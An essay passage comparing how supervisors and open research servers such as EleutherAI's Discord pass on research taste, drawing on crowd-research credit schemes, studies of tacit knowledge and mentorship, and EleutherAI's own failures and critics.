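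The organisers first had participants assess one another anonymously, but the comments were needlessly negative. The mood improved after the organisers made names public and let people choose whose work to comment on. Discord is closer to the second arrangement, because members have lasting usernames and choose what to answer. Vaish and colleagues don't say whether the friendlier comments also led to better work.

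### Who chose the ideas

Vaish and colleagues traced the origins of the ideas in the human-computer interaction project, which was designing a new marketplace for small paid online jobs. They sorted the weekly submissions by theme and found that two published papers grew out of problems the crowd had raised in the first week, such as low wages and a lack of trust in the results. Participants also made 84 per cent of the edits to one paper, about the same share as the same professor's doctoral students had made in five earlier papers, which averaged 85 per cent.

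These percentages don't capture the professor's role in choosing which of the participants' many ideas to pass back to the group. He dropped a proposal for a mobile version of the marketplace because other researchers had already covered the subject, and another because it was a practical problem rather than a research goal. Vaish and colleagues say that the professors mostly filtered out bad ideas and promoted good ones, as they would with their own students.

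A large group of novices could produce ideas good enough for leading conferences, but an expert identified them. Voting helped remove submissions that were incomplete or showed little understanding. Noticing that a proposal is confused takes much less knowledge than recognizing that someone has already published the idea. A research server has plenty of people who can spot a confused proposal, but whether anyone points out earlier work depends on who is online and interested.

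The participants may have developed some taste of their own by watching the professor choose. If their votes moved closer to his choices over the weeks, that would suggest they were learning his standards. The programme's records could help to show whether this happened, but he mostly read submissions that had already done well in the vote, so he would also need to judge a random sample of the rest. Vaish and colleagues don't report a test like this.

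The computer vision project gave participants less direction. Its aim was deliberately vague at first, and they spent weeks writing competing proposals. When the professor chose one, many of the others became discouraged, and some teams became far less active. The later projects developed ideas collectively to avoid such an abrupt choice. But researchers have to learn to give up on ideas, including good ones. A supervisor can usually help them choose the next idea, but a volunteer on a server may not have that help and can leave at any time.

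Experts also made mistakes. The human-computer interaction group submitted a paper with 50 authors, and the conference rejected it mainly because it tried to cover too many lines of research. The group then split the material and published two full papers. The computer vision project published a poster but stopped after its professor went on sabbatical. An open server with several experienced members should survive one person's absence more easily than a project that relies on one supervisor.

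### How the crowd divided the credit

With dozens of authors on a paper, no professor could know what each of them had done. Vaish and colleagues therefore asked everyone to divide 100 points privately among the others, according to how much they had contributed. They then adjusted the totals with a version of PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. A participant i gets the score

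ρᵢ = (1 − d)/N + d × Σₚ ρₚC(p, i)

where N is the number of participants, C(p, i) is the share of p's points that went to i, and d is a constant, typically 0.85. The sum runs over all participants. Everyone's score depends on everyone else's, so a computer repeats the calculation, feeding each round's scores into the next.

Points therefore raise a score more when they come from people who have earned credit themselves. In a group of ten, someone who gets no points has a score of 0.15/10, or 0.015. If that person gives half of their points to a friend, the friend's score rises by 0.85 × 0.015 × 0.5, or about 0.006. If someone with a score of 0.2 does the same, the friend's score rises by 0.085, more than thirteen times as much. Friends who give all their points to one another gain little unless outsiders also value their work. The organisers also limited how much of a person's score could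 go to any one recipient.

In one case, a large team that rarely worked with people outside it gave nearly all its points to its leader, who would have been second author by simple totals but was fifth by the adjusted scores. The adjustment reduced the advantage of sending many Slack messages by about two-thirds and gave more weight to writing code and leading tasks. The professor and the task leaders then set the score needed for authorship. On one paper, 36 people passed it, and the other 41 who were still active appeared in the acknowledgements.

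Most participants thought the order was fair, but the system caused a lot of resentment. The points were private, so people could only guess who had marked them down. One participant complained that some people turned up two days before a deadline, talked a lot and became authors.

A research server could use something like this to recognise people who give useful comments on many projects and now get an acknowledgement at most. It would add little to a paper with five authors who all know what the others did. It also couldn't stop outsiders from using members' ideas without credit. Phang and colleagues warn that people can take an idea from EleutherAI's public channels and publish it this way, and say that the group has cited its own tweets to correct the record. Because the score reflects what other participants value, a server made up mostly of beginners could reward a confident person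 with poor judgement.

### What happened to the participants

After ten weeks, 15 per cent of those who had signed up for the human-computer interaction project were still active, as were 29 per cent of those who had posted on Slack at least once. Vaish and colleagues measured activity by Slack messages, so they counted anyone who was still silently reading or watching the meetings as having left. EleutherAI's summer programme kept about 70 per cent of its participants for a month, but it had selected them and ran for less than half as long. An open server admits everyone, as the human-computer interaction project did, but has no weekly goal, so it could easily keep fewer than 15 per cent.

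The organisers surveyed 173 active and inactive participants about why people dropped out. The most common reason was being unable to catch up after exams (53 per cent), followed by the time commitment (35 per cent) and losing friends or teammates (17 per cent). Catching up is easier on research servers, because a volunteer with no weekly deadline can leave for a month and then read what they missed, but nobody will notice that they are gone.

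The three projects' first posters list 184 author places, including some held by the professors and assistants. That is about 11 places for every 100 people who signed up. Of the 33 people who answered a survey about their recommendation letters, 21 had received an offer from a university or company. At least half of the respondents had no other letter from an institution in the world's top 500. Participants went on to study at Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT.

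Those offers are evidence that the letters worked. They are weaker evidence of what people learned, because the professors wrote strong letters for the strongest contributors, some of whom might have done well anyway. The programme's leaders also ran the evaluation themselves, without a comparison group, and proposed a randomised trial or long-term study as future work. It seems clear that a professor at a well-known university helped these students in a way that the votes of 1,600 other participants could not. Most open servers offer nothing similar unless a senior member gets to know a newcomer's work well enough to vouch for it.

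### Who came to Polymath

In the Polymath projects, which began in 2009 on the blog of Timothy Gowers, a prominent Cambridge mathematician, mathematicians worked on unsolved problems in public. Anyone could read the discussion and comment, so the projects are a simple test of whether novices will contribute when experts are present.

Vaish and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur, which found that nearly all the participants it examined were academic staff or doctoral students and that 86 per cent had published papers. Only one was known to be a woman. Women made up 28 per cent of the participants in Crowd Research, which set out to recruit people from all over the world and gave them tasks they could do.

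The Polymath figures probably understate how many novices would contribute to a machine-learning project. A beginner may need years of study to understand a question in advanced mathematics, but machine learning has more tasks for people who can program and don't yet know the theory. They can run an experiment and report what happened. The figures are a better guide to theoretical alignment work, where a newcomer has little to offer except an argument. Some novices may have learned a lot from reading the mathematicians' discussion, but a count of commenters excludes anyone who only read.

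The credit arrangements gave novices little reason to speak up. Polymath published under a collective name, "DHJ Polymath", which avoids quarrels over author order but doesn't help a student show an admissions committee what they did.

### Inside open AI projects

Researchers have begun to study open AI projects directly. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that had released language models. The projects were run by groups ranging from volunteers to large technology companies, in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The researchers name EleutherAI, BigScience and a newer project called Marin as pioneers of developing models with a community from the start. Most groups invite people in after they release a model.

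The interviews suggest that a project's openness varies by type of work and by stage. People can contribute to a model, its data, software, evaluation, computing or community, and each requires different expertise and gives outsiders a different amount of access. Collaboration tends to be small and selective early on and to widen after release. Khan's route into EleutherAI fits this pattern, since he started by using the Pythia models after they came out.

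Wider participation after a model's release doesn't necessarily produce apprentices. Linåker and colleagues cite earlier research on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which found that users gather around a new model and soon move on to the next. They tend to ask for documentation or support instead of helping to improve the model. A newcomer who follows each release will try many tools but may never stay with one group long enough for its members to learn what the newcomer can do.

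The study drew on interviews with developers who already had a place in a project, and covered how they organised their work and why they took part. It wasn't designed to measure what newcomers learned or why others left. But its account of timing is relevant to research taste, because people make many of the decisions that require taste early, when they choose what to build, which data to use and what to leave out. In most of the field, outsiders arrive after those decisions. Marin has tried to make the whole process public from the first day by proposing and reviewing changes in the open, as open-source projects do, and EleutherAI's project channels have long let newcomers read the discussion before decisions are made.

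## How supervisors pass on research taste, and how open channels compare

A student with a good supervisor takes part in decisions that people outside a project usually don't see. The student suggests an experiment, and the supervisor explains that a smaller one would answer the same question, or that any result would be ambiguous. After hundreds of these conversations over a few years, many students can raise the objections themselves. Similar conversations happen in open channels, but they are less often about the learner's own ideas.

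### How people learn to judge research

In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, separates taste from technique. In machine learning, technique includes programming and training models, while taste means picking good problems and good ways to attack them. Olah thinks taste is probably harder to develop.

Neel Nanda thinks research taste is slow to develop because researchers get very little practice at it. He compares a new researcher to an untrained neural network, which improves by getting feedback on many examples. A poor choice of problem takes much longer to notice than a bug, so a learner might fix hundreds of bugs in a year but choose only two or three problems. Nanda's definition of taste covers every decision in a project that has no obvious right answer, including which odd results to investigate. He expects people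 to improve first at the decisions whose results arrive soonest.

Learners can partly make up for the shortage by watching other people make research choices, especially if they can hear the reasons and see what the alternatives were. Published papers leave most of this out. Nanda still recommends trying to predict a paper's methods and results before reading them, but he warns that even great papers contain choices made for no good reason.

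It helps more to make a judgement and have someone with better taste correct it. Nanda tells people to guess their mentor's answer before asking a question. If they guess wrong, they should find out what the mentor knew that they didn't, then restate the reasoning in their own words until the mentor agrees they understand it. Olah's preferred exercise starts with writing a list of research ideas, which a more experienced researcher can then rate.

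Suppose a student ranks ten ideas and the supervisor moves the student's favourite to eighth place because the effect would be too small to measure in any model they can afford to train. In half an hour, the student has learned something that might have taken three months to discover by doing the project, and can check the other nine ideas for the same fault. But the student is learning to predict the supervisor's judgement, which may be wrong.

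Only the results of real projects can correct both of them, and results are hard to interpret. A good idea can fail because of a bug, and a successful idea's reputation can change later, as happened with sparse autoencoders. Nanda suggests writing down predictions first, so that people can't misremember what they expected. He finds that people usually become confident in their intuitions well before those intuitions are any good. Many of the people he mentors start out too attached to flawed ideas, and seeing a few of those ideas fail tends to help.

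Nanda also says that research taste from other fields often transfers poorly and can bring unhelpful habits. Many of the people who did well on EleutherAI's server came from other sciences or from software. They may have known how to run a careful experiment but still needed someone to tell them which experiments machine-learning researchers would care about.

### Why instructions are not enough

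Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge and gave riding a bicycle as one example. Cyclists who start to fall to one side steer slightly towards that side, which brings them upright. Most cyclists can't state this rule, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off.

Polanyi calls the rules of an art "maxims" in a passage from *Personal Knowledge* (1958) reproduced in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020). Maxims can guide people who already have some practical knowledge, but "they cannot replace this knowledge". Research advice is mostly maxims. "Start with the simplest version of the experiment" is good advice, but a beginner who follows it may remove the one complication that made the experiment worth doing.

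Polanyi thought people learned such things by imitation. In another passage, which appears in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he writes that an apprentice who watches a master unconsciously picks up the rules of the art, including some the master doesn't know about. To do this, the apprentice has to trust the master and copy without criticising. This is a strong argument for having a supervisor, but it also means apprentices will pick up the master's bad habits, since they can't yet tell which ones are bad.

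The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which anyone could tell whether knowledge had been passed on. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how British laboratories learned to build a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was small, and someone who had built one before could make the simplest version in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited the five North American laboratories where the knowledge had come from.

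Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked in one. People often came home from a visit, built a laser that didn't work, and had to call or go back.

Collins later explained one of the reasons in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the capacitor in a metal frame close to the electrode, so they built a frame too.

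Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously found the machining impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that talking to the other British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Beginners in machine learning face the same difficulty when deciding which of the fifty settings in a paper's appendix matter.

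Some of these successful contacts were telephone calls, which is encouraging for Discord because it means people didn't always have to be in the same room. But Collins added in a 1985 book that nobody succeeded with help from a middleman who hadn't built the laser. On a busy server, a newcomer may well get an answer from someone who has read about a method but never used it, and may have no way of telling.

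### What passes between people who work together

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes an even slower case. A material's Q measures how long it rings after being struck. For about 20 years, a Moscow team had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, and nobody outside Moscow had got past about 50 million. Physicists from Glasgow visited Moscow for a week in 1998, and a member of the Moscow team then spent a week in Glasgow, but they didn't get a high reading on either visit. The Glasgow group spent three more weeks alone trying 20 ways of suspending a crystal the visitor had left behind, and failed again. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and said the crystal wasn't as good as he had thought.

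The Glasgow physicists could reasonably have dismissed the Russian results, but they had watched the visiting Russian physicist work and seen that his suggestions helped. He came back in 1999, and after another week they measured a value above 100 million. One of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Deciding whether to continue after repeated failure takes research taste, and the Glasgow group decided correctly because they trusted a particular person. Members of a Discord server can come to trust the person behind a username by reading their posts over several months, but a newcomer whose replication has just failed needs to know right away whom to trust.

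Collins lists several kinds of knowledge that pass by personal contact, and some of them can also be shared well in a text channel. Researchers leave details out of papers because journals lack space or because they want to keep an advantage. EleutherAI's members had no page limit and often shared these details. Other knowledge is easier to show than to describe, and in machine learning a member can paste in the code or the graph.

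The hardest kinds of knowledge to pass on in a channel are those that neither person realises need saying. Two researchers may pay attention to different parts of an experiment, so a step goes unmentioned and the other person doesn't think to ask about it. Or someone may have a useful habit without realising that it matters. A researcher who always reads thirty of a model's answers before believing the average score might never mention this in a chat, but a student at the next desk would notice. Sharing a screen during a call would help, but EleutherAI's members did almost everything in text.

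Collins doubts that scientists can manage with remote contact alone. He told Physics Today that online conferences work reasonably well for people who already know one another, but that his surveys, which were still small, suggested people were becoming less satisfied with them. Brian Uzzi, who studies mentoring at Northwestern University, has similar worries about remote work, according to Kellogg Insight. Neither was talking about a group that runs all its experiments on computers and writes down most of what it does. EleutherAI's volunteers learned to train a 20-billion-parameter model this way, which is harder than many things people learn in person.

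That was mostly technique, and so was building a laser. Collins could tell when a laser worked because its beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. He also studied physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, but he couldn't tell whose detectors worked because the physicists disagreed. Research taste is more like the detectors, because a student may have to rely on other people's opinions of a choice for years before there is better evidence.

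### Do successful scientists train successful scientists?

The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States for a book published in 1977, and many of them had learned from other laureates. *Social stratification in science* (2024), which revisits her work, reports that ten laureates together trained 30 of the 71 American laureates she studied. These teachers helped their students recognise big, risky problems and encouraged them to take those problems on, which is close to passing on research taste.

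But they had also chosen their students. Eminent scientists looked for the most promising students, ambitious students sought out the best scientists, and Zuckerman thought this mutual search was central to how the elite formed. According to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*, most future laureates had been selective about their mentors and had generally joined them before either had won the prize, so they couldn't simply have followed the prizes. They may have been good judges of scientists before anyone taught them taste in problems. Over half also had fathers who were scientists, science teachers, engineers or physicians, who could have told them whom to work with.

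Many masters also nominated their former students for the Nobel Prize and lobbied for them, sometimes strenuously. Elisabeth Crawford, a historian who worked in the Nobel archives, objected that little separated the laureates from other leading American scientists except a series of decisions in Sweden. Zuckerman accepted that many scientists without the prize were just as good. Her interviews are valuable descriptions of what students thought they had learned, but she couldn't separately measure how much teaching, selection and sponsorship contributed to the link between laureates.

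In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) studied a much larger group of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They used an online family tree of the subject to count how many students each mathematician went on to train. Mathematics suited the study because advisors don't usually put their names on students' papers, as R&D World explains, so a student's publications don't directly add to the advisor's record.

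To find out what to expect by chance, Malmgren and colleagues compared the real family tree with 1,000 artificial ones. In each artificial tree, they shuffled students among advisors who had someone graduating in the same year, and left everyone's own number of students unchanged. When advisors trained ten or more students over their careers, the students from the first third of the advisor's career went on to train 29 per cent more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31 per cent fewer. Students of advisors who trained fewer than three went on to train 37 per cent more than expected.

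An advisor's taste presumably doesn't get much worse with age, so the decline suggests that something else matters, and the obvious candidate is attention. An eminent mathematician with many students and duties has less time for each student than someone with only one or two. If attention is the reason, a famous supervisor who is never available may be less helpful than an ordinary one who is, and an open server with attentive members could compete with the famous supervisor.

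Malmgren and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. Students who wanted to become advisors might have preferred younger mentors, in which case selection would explain the difference. Comparing the same kind of advisor at different ages removes some of the effect of the advisor's talent, but it doesn't account for differences between students or for sponsorship. The number of students someone trains is also a strange measure of what they learned, although it was higher for members of the US National Academy of Sciences and rose with the number of papers a mathematician published. In The Scientist's *New scientists, better mentors?*, an outside commenter called the measure interesting but doubted that it covered every part of the relationship.

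### Mentors who had not yet won their prizes

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried harder to control for selection. They followed 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who published between 1960 and 2017. They matched each mentor who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who looked the same on 11 measures up to the year of the prize, including citations, number of students and university rank. They assumed that mentors who looked equally good would attract equally good students. The future winners, however, already had some ability to do prizewinning work, which their students could learn.

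Students of the future winners were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes themselves. After Ma and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as the students' citations and co-authors, the figure fell to 2.1. That may be too low, because a student who learned to choose good problems would get more citations, and the adjustment removes part of that benefit. It may also be too high if the matching missed something students could see, since one scientist can be far more impressive in conversation than another with a similar record.

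The two groups of students did look alike when they started, with first jobs at universities of similar rank. For roughly the first ten years, those with future prizewinners as mentors had fewer citations, averaging 28 a year against 37, but then they overtook the others. The delay fits better with the students having learned to choose problems whose value took longer to show than with their mentors' influence having simply got them opportunities. One would expect an advantage from influence to appear early. Counting papers a year or two after a programme ends, as MATS and EleutherAI do, could therefore miss the benefit of good teaching or even make it look like a disadvantage.

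Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with students who had left at least ten years before their mentor won a prize, and these students were 5.7 times as likely to win one themselves. They could hardly have chosen the mentor because of the prize. Sponsorship is harder to rule out, because a mentor who has won a prize can nominate former students for others, however long ago they left.

Compared with other students, the most successful ones worked on topics less like their mentor's and wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. Ma and colleagues think these students had learned something they could apply to new problems, such as how to choose and frame a question. If students had benefited mainly from joining a fashionable line of research, those who stayed in it should have done better. Alternatively, the most able students may have been the ones with the confidence to move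 away from their mentor's work. Prize committees may also give less credit to someone whose best papers were written with a famous mentor.

None of these studies measured taste directly. That would require asking students to judge research ideas before and after training, then waiting to see which ideas worked. Researchers would also have to assign students to mentors at random, which Ma and colleagues reject because it could harm the students' careers. Still, together with what laureates told Zuckerman, the evidence makes it likely that some mentors teach judgement that students continue to use when they move to other topics, though it doesn't show that only a supervisor can teach it.

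### Two lineages in safety research

An advisor lineage is a chain of researchers in which each person trained the next. AI safety is too young to have long lineages, but two short ones show how differently supervisors can work.

Jacob Steinhardt, senior author on the tuned lens paper, earned his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang and now runs a research group at Berkeley. In an American computer science group like his, a new doctoral student often starts with a problem that the advisor or an older student already has in mind, and chooses more freely after the first paper or two. Students typically meet their advisor about once a week and also present work to the rest of the group. The doctorate takes around five years, long enough for them to see several projects succeed or fail.

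Steinhardt's former students and collaborators have gone in different directions. Dan Hendrycks, whose other advisor was Dawn Song, led the work on MMLU, the exam EleutherAI's members had so much trouble scoring, and now directs the Center for AI Safety. Collin Burns worked with Steinhardt on using a model's activations to find out whether it treats a statement as true, then went to OpenAI and studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Danny Halawi studied how models come to repeat wrong answers from their prompts. All three have studied models' knowledge and abilities, but with different methods. This fits what Ma and colleagues would expect, though three people are far too few to confirm it. Berkeley could also choose from many strong applicants, so selection may explain some of their success.

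Nanda's mentoring through MATS is faster and more concentrated. He learned interpretability at Anthropic, on the team that Olah led. Applicants who reach his online exploration phase try short projects, and he takes the strongest into the full programme, where they meet a mentor weekly. He advises beginners to start by practising the skills that give quick feedback, and to rely on a mentor or an established line of work when choosing a problem. He has also published long lists of open problems, so people he has never met can get some of the same help.

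Nanda's mentees mostly stay in interpretability, and some have joined his team at Google DeepMind. In 2024, a group of them led by Andy Arditi found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses a harmful request. A few months with Nanda can lead to an important paper, but there is time for only one or two problems, so it is harder to tell whether a mentee can find the next one. The two lineages also overlap, as Steinhardt was the senior author on one of Nanda's early papers. Nanda has no doctorate, but he learned from two of the most experienced people in the field.

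### How many judgements a learner receives

Supervised students get far more feedback on their own ideas than most people on a server do. The following numbers are invented to illustrate what the difference depends on.

Over 26 weeks, a student who meets a supervisor in 22 of them and discusses three of their own ideas or decisions each time gets 66 informed judgements. A neglected student who meets the supervisor once a month gets 18. A server member who posts one idea a week gets about 9 (26 × ½ × 2 × ⅓), if half the posts get two replies each and one reply in three comes from someone who knows the subject well. A bolder member who posts three times a week and gets replies at the same rate receives 26.

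| Learner (invented figures) | Ideas put forward | Informed judgements | Number of critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with weekly meetings | 66 | 66 | 1 |
| Student with monthly meetings | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| Server member posting once a week | 26 | About 9 | Perhaps 6 |
| Server member posting three times a week | 78 | 26 | Perhaps 15 |

The bold server member does better than the neglected student. The cautious member does badly, and would get only about 12 judgements even if 71 per cent of their posts received a reply, as first proposals did in the JavaScript projects. Anyone who persuaded an experienced researcher to rate a list of ten ideas would get more judgements in one afternoon than the cautious member gets in six months. Joining a project with an experienced co-author would raise the number even more, because the learner would then have something close to a weekly meeting.

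The table leaves out what people learn from judgements on other people's ideas. A member who reads ten good judgements a week will have seen 260 by the end of 26 weeks. Each one teaches less than a judgement on the member's own idea, because readers can easily persuade themselves that they would have said the same.

### Supervisor and channel compared

A supervisor or an open server can supply a first problem, but they differ more in how they guide later choices. A supervisor who watched the first project can let the student choose more of the second, and object if the choice is bad. Server members can choose whatever they like from the first day, but nobody is responsible for noticing when someone's third idea has the same fault as their first.

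In an open channel, a learner may get an answer in minutes, while a supervised student would have to wait for the next meeting. The answer can also be very thorough. Robert Huben ran his own simulation to check a comparison in the sparse autoencoder work, which is more than many supervisors would do. But he did it because he was interested, and a supervisor's comments are more dependable because a learner can't count on a stranger's interest.

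A server gives learners more critics, and some evidence suggests that this helps them. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields and found that those with several doctoral supervisors went on to train more students than those with one. When the supervisors came from very different fields, their students were more likely to train many people, but also more likely to train none. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) looked at 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedicine, and found that those who combined ideas from their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors were more likely to succeed.

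All of these mentors had a continuing duty to the person they trained, which a server's critics usually don't have. The critics' opinions are also less independent than they may appear, because people can read earlier replies before writing their own. If a respected member dismisses an idea immediately, the others may not bother to think about it. A learner could avoid this by asking a few people privately and comparing their answers, but then others on the server couldn't learn from the discussion.

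Servers are better than supervisors at showing failed work, at least to people who know what to search for. A supervisor remembers fewer failures but can bring up the relevant one when a student needs it, for example by explaining why the same idea didn't work when somebody tried it in 2019. Students in a research group also hear about one another's failures every week. An isolated student with a busy supervisor may see almost none, and would probably learn a lot from reading a public channel.

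Normally, only a supervisor can tell a learner to stop. Server members can advise stopping, and EleutherAI could refuse to let a project use its processors, but volunteers with their own computers can carry on as long as they like. This freedom wastes a lot of time but occasionally turns out well. The inventors of the laser Collins studied built it after people had assured them that the principle couldn't work, and the first journal they tried rejected their article as not particularly interesting. But they were experienced physicists, who had better grounds than a beginner would for ignoring the advice.

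Supervisors are also much better sponsors than most people on a server. Sponsorship matters a great deal to learners, but it also makes supervised students look better trained than they are. Comparing their careers with those of people who learned on a server will therefore exaggerate the difference in how much taste each group learned.

Learners in both settings inherit assumptions along with skills. Ma and colleagues cite an older survey in which 62 highly productive mentors named their most successful protégés. They overwhelmingly chose people whose careers were essentially the same as their own. A student who wants such a mentor's approval has a reason to follow the same path, although the later evidence suggests that leaving it is wiser. Disagreements on a server can expose some of these assumptions, but not the ones that everybody there shares. In 2024, Nanda's mentees and EleutherAI's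 volunteers were both working on sparse autoencoders, so a learner who joined either group that year would probably have started on the same problem. In 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave the method a lower priority after disappointing tests.

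## Recorded failures, criticisms and blind spots

Members of a server notice when nobody turns up to work, and EleutherAI has been frank about that kind of failure. The assumptions that members all share are harder for them to see. EleutherAI's critics have mostly worried about other things, such as whether a group concerned about AI safety should have been building language models at all.

### Jobs that volunteers neglect

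In its hurry to start training GPT-NeoX-20B, the EleutherAI team forgot to allow enough storage for all the checkpoints it wanted to keep. Members didn't want to disturb the run, so they agreed to move files to slower storage by hand whenever space ran low. They forgot more than once, and the run crashed. EleutherAI tells the story as a joke against itself. It is also a good example of a job that volunteers neglect, because the work took little skill, taught them nothing new and got attention only when it wasn't done.

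According to EleutherAI, Connor Leahy founded Conjecture partly because he had found that you can't get people to do boring things unless you pay them. He was explaining why he had left to start a company, so he had a reason to stress the limits of volunteering. But Phang and colleagues describe the same problem. They add that EleutherAI was fortunate to have motivated members and high-profile projects, so a less famous server would probably have more trouble getting boring work done.

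People will do dull work unpaid while it still gets them something. Laurence Golding's month of data processing seems to contradict Leahy, but Golding was new, the job was his way in, and his name went on two papers. People tend to stop doing such work once they have skills and contacts, which is when they would be most useful to newcomers.

### The lull of April to July 2022

Much of the harm from the 2022 departures, including those of Conjecture's founders, came from their effect on the people who stayed. EleutherAI describes a vicious cycle in which each member who went to work on a project elsewhere gave the next one less reason to stay. EleutherAI led very little work of its own in those months, mainly a paper on VQGAN-CLIP, an image generator that members had built a year earlier and never written up.

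Nobody on the server had a duty to people who were still learning. EleutherAI doesn't describe what happened to anyone who was halfway through a first project when the most experienced members left.

Stella Biderman complained that the server taught highly paid skills and then asked for free labour. She was talking about the difficulty of keeping people, but the arrangement also raises a question of fairness. People with savings or an undemanding job could give the server months of work in return, while those who needed an income had to leave when an employer made an offer. The best reply is that volunteers got something valuable, could leave whenever they liked, and helped to make models that anyone may use. A company would find the same terms harder to defend, because it would keep the profits.

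Paying people solved part of the problem. Biderman worked to help current and former core contributors find funding to work on EleutherAI as a part-time job, and Stability AI supported the recovery. By early 2023, when EleutherAI became an institute, its organisers had concluded that most contributors couldn't keep up research on top of a forty-hour week. The institute can tell its paid staff to check results or answer questions, but it mostly pays people who have already proved themselves. Beginners who offer to help on the server are still volunteers.

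### Ideas taken without credit

Anyone who can read a project's channel can copy the project. Phang and colleagues worry most about companies and well-funded academic groups, which can carry out some ideas faster than volunteers can. Members cite their own tweets to show that an idea was theirs, and they use EleutherAI's blog to document findings they don't write up formally. Phang and colleagues admit this isn't always enough, but accept the loss because openness has done the group so much good.

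Sharing ideas openly despite the risk of theft is sensible for an organisation with many ideas, but less so for a newcomer who has only one. A doctoral student whose idea is taken still has an advisor who knows whose it was and can say so in a reference. The newcomer has some dated messages, which are better proof than a private notebook if anyone looks them up. Phang and colleagues don't cite a specific theft or estimate how often it happens, so the risk could be small. A nervous beginner might still keep an idea private and so get no comments on it.

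### Abandoned projects and silent members

Many projects on research servers go nowhere, as Gunness reports in *On open-science research labs on discord, and getting more people*. Often the members stop being active. Sometimes the project was never good, or the person who proposed it wanted to post an idea but not do the research. Gunness also describes newcomers who can't believe that they might spend a hundred hours on something and produce nothing worthwhile, and who take criticism of their work as a personal attack.

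Abandoning a project can be the right decision, and two weeks is little time to spend learning that an idea won't work. But people who drift away have little reason to write down why, so the next person to read the channel may not be able to tell whether the idea was bad or its author left for another reason, such as a new job.

Gunness writes that in a few groups, an administrator who knows the subject acts as a research manager, helping with hard problems and introducing people to other researchers. Gunness also recommends weekly check-ins, a task board and apprenticeships. These measures make someone responsible for noticing when a member stops participating, which brings the server closer to having supervisors.

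Other people join and never speak. Gunness suspects a wider problem with work ethic. That seems harsh, because EleutherAI asks learners mainly to observe, and some of the silent members may be doing that. According to Gunness, others are overwhelmed by the number of options or can't tell from a badly worded project post how to help. Project leaders could fix the wording in an afternoon.

Structured programmes deal with silence by giving each person a group and a task, and SOAR kept most of its participants for a month, but these programmes depend on someone to run them. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes a programme in which people were to work on the hard part of alignment for up to five weeks. Of the 298 who signed up, about 15 took part. The organiser blames largely fixable mistakes, including starting two weeks late and promising personal feedback to the first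 300 applicants while expecting to delegate that work.

### Did EleutherAI make AI more powerful than safe?

Some safety researchers object to capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful, because it leaves less time to learn how to control them. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on reducing catastrophic risks, rejected an application Leahy made on EleutherAI's behalf for roughly this reason. Oliver Habryka, who took part in the decision and also speaks for the forum LessWrong, wrote in an email that EleutherAI "sure mostly seemed like capabilities-research", but that the fund would have been interested in paying some of the same people to work on alignment. He published the email in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a 2023 dialogue with the writer OliviaJ.

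Habryka isn't a neutral witness, since the email is a list of complaints about Leahy and Conjecture. But his description fits EleutherAI's early output, which was mostly a training dataset and several language models. His account is also quite favourable to the people on the server, because the fund apparently thought some of them could do good safety research.

The fullest defence of releasing large models is EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model*, a blog post written while the group was still trying to build something like GPT-3. It argues that researchers need access to a model to understand how it works, and OpenAI hadn't released GPT-3. Smaller models weren't enough, because some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, become noticeable only in large ones. GPT-3 already existed and hadn't caused a catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that another model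 of that size wouldn't either. It said it would not release an unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

Later work supports part of this argument. Both 2023 interpretability papers that came partly from the server depended on open models. But the larger of the two models in the sparse autoencoder study was only about a fiftieth the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, so openness mattered much more to that study than size did.

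EleutherAI also argued that its releases would do little extra harm. It said OpenAI had done more than 99 per cent of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed everyone that a simple method worked at a large enough scale. That percentage is an opinion. EleutherAI's own record only partly supports the argument. It took more than eighteen months to produce GPT-NeoX-20B, which had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3, so volunteers evidently couldn't copy GPT-3 easily. But the release didn't give the richest companies a model they couldn't build themselves.

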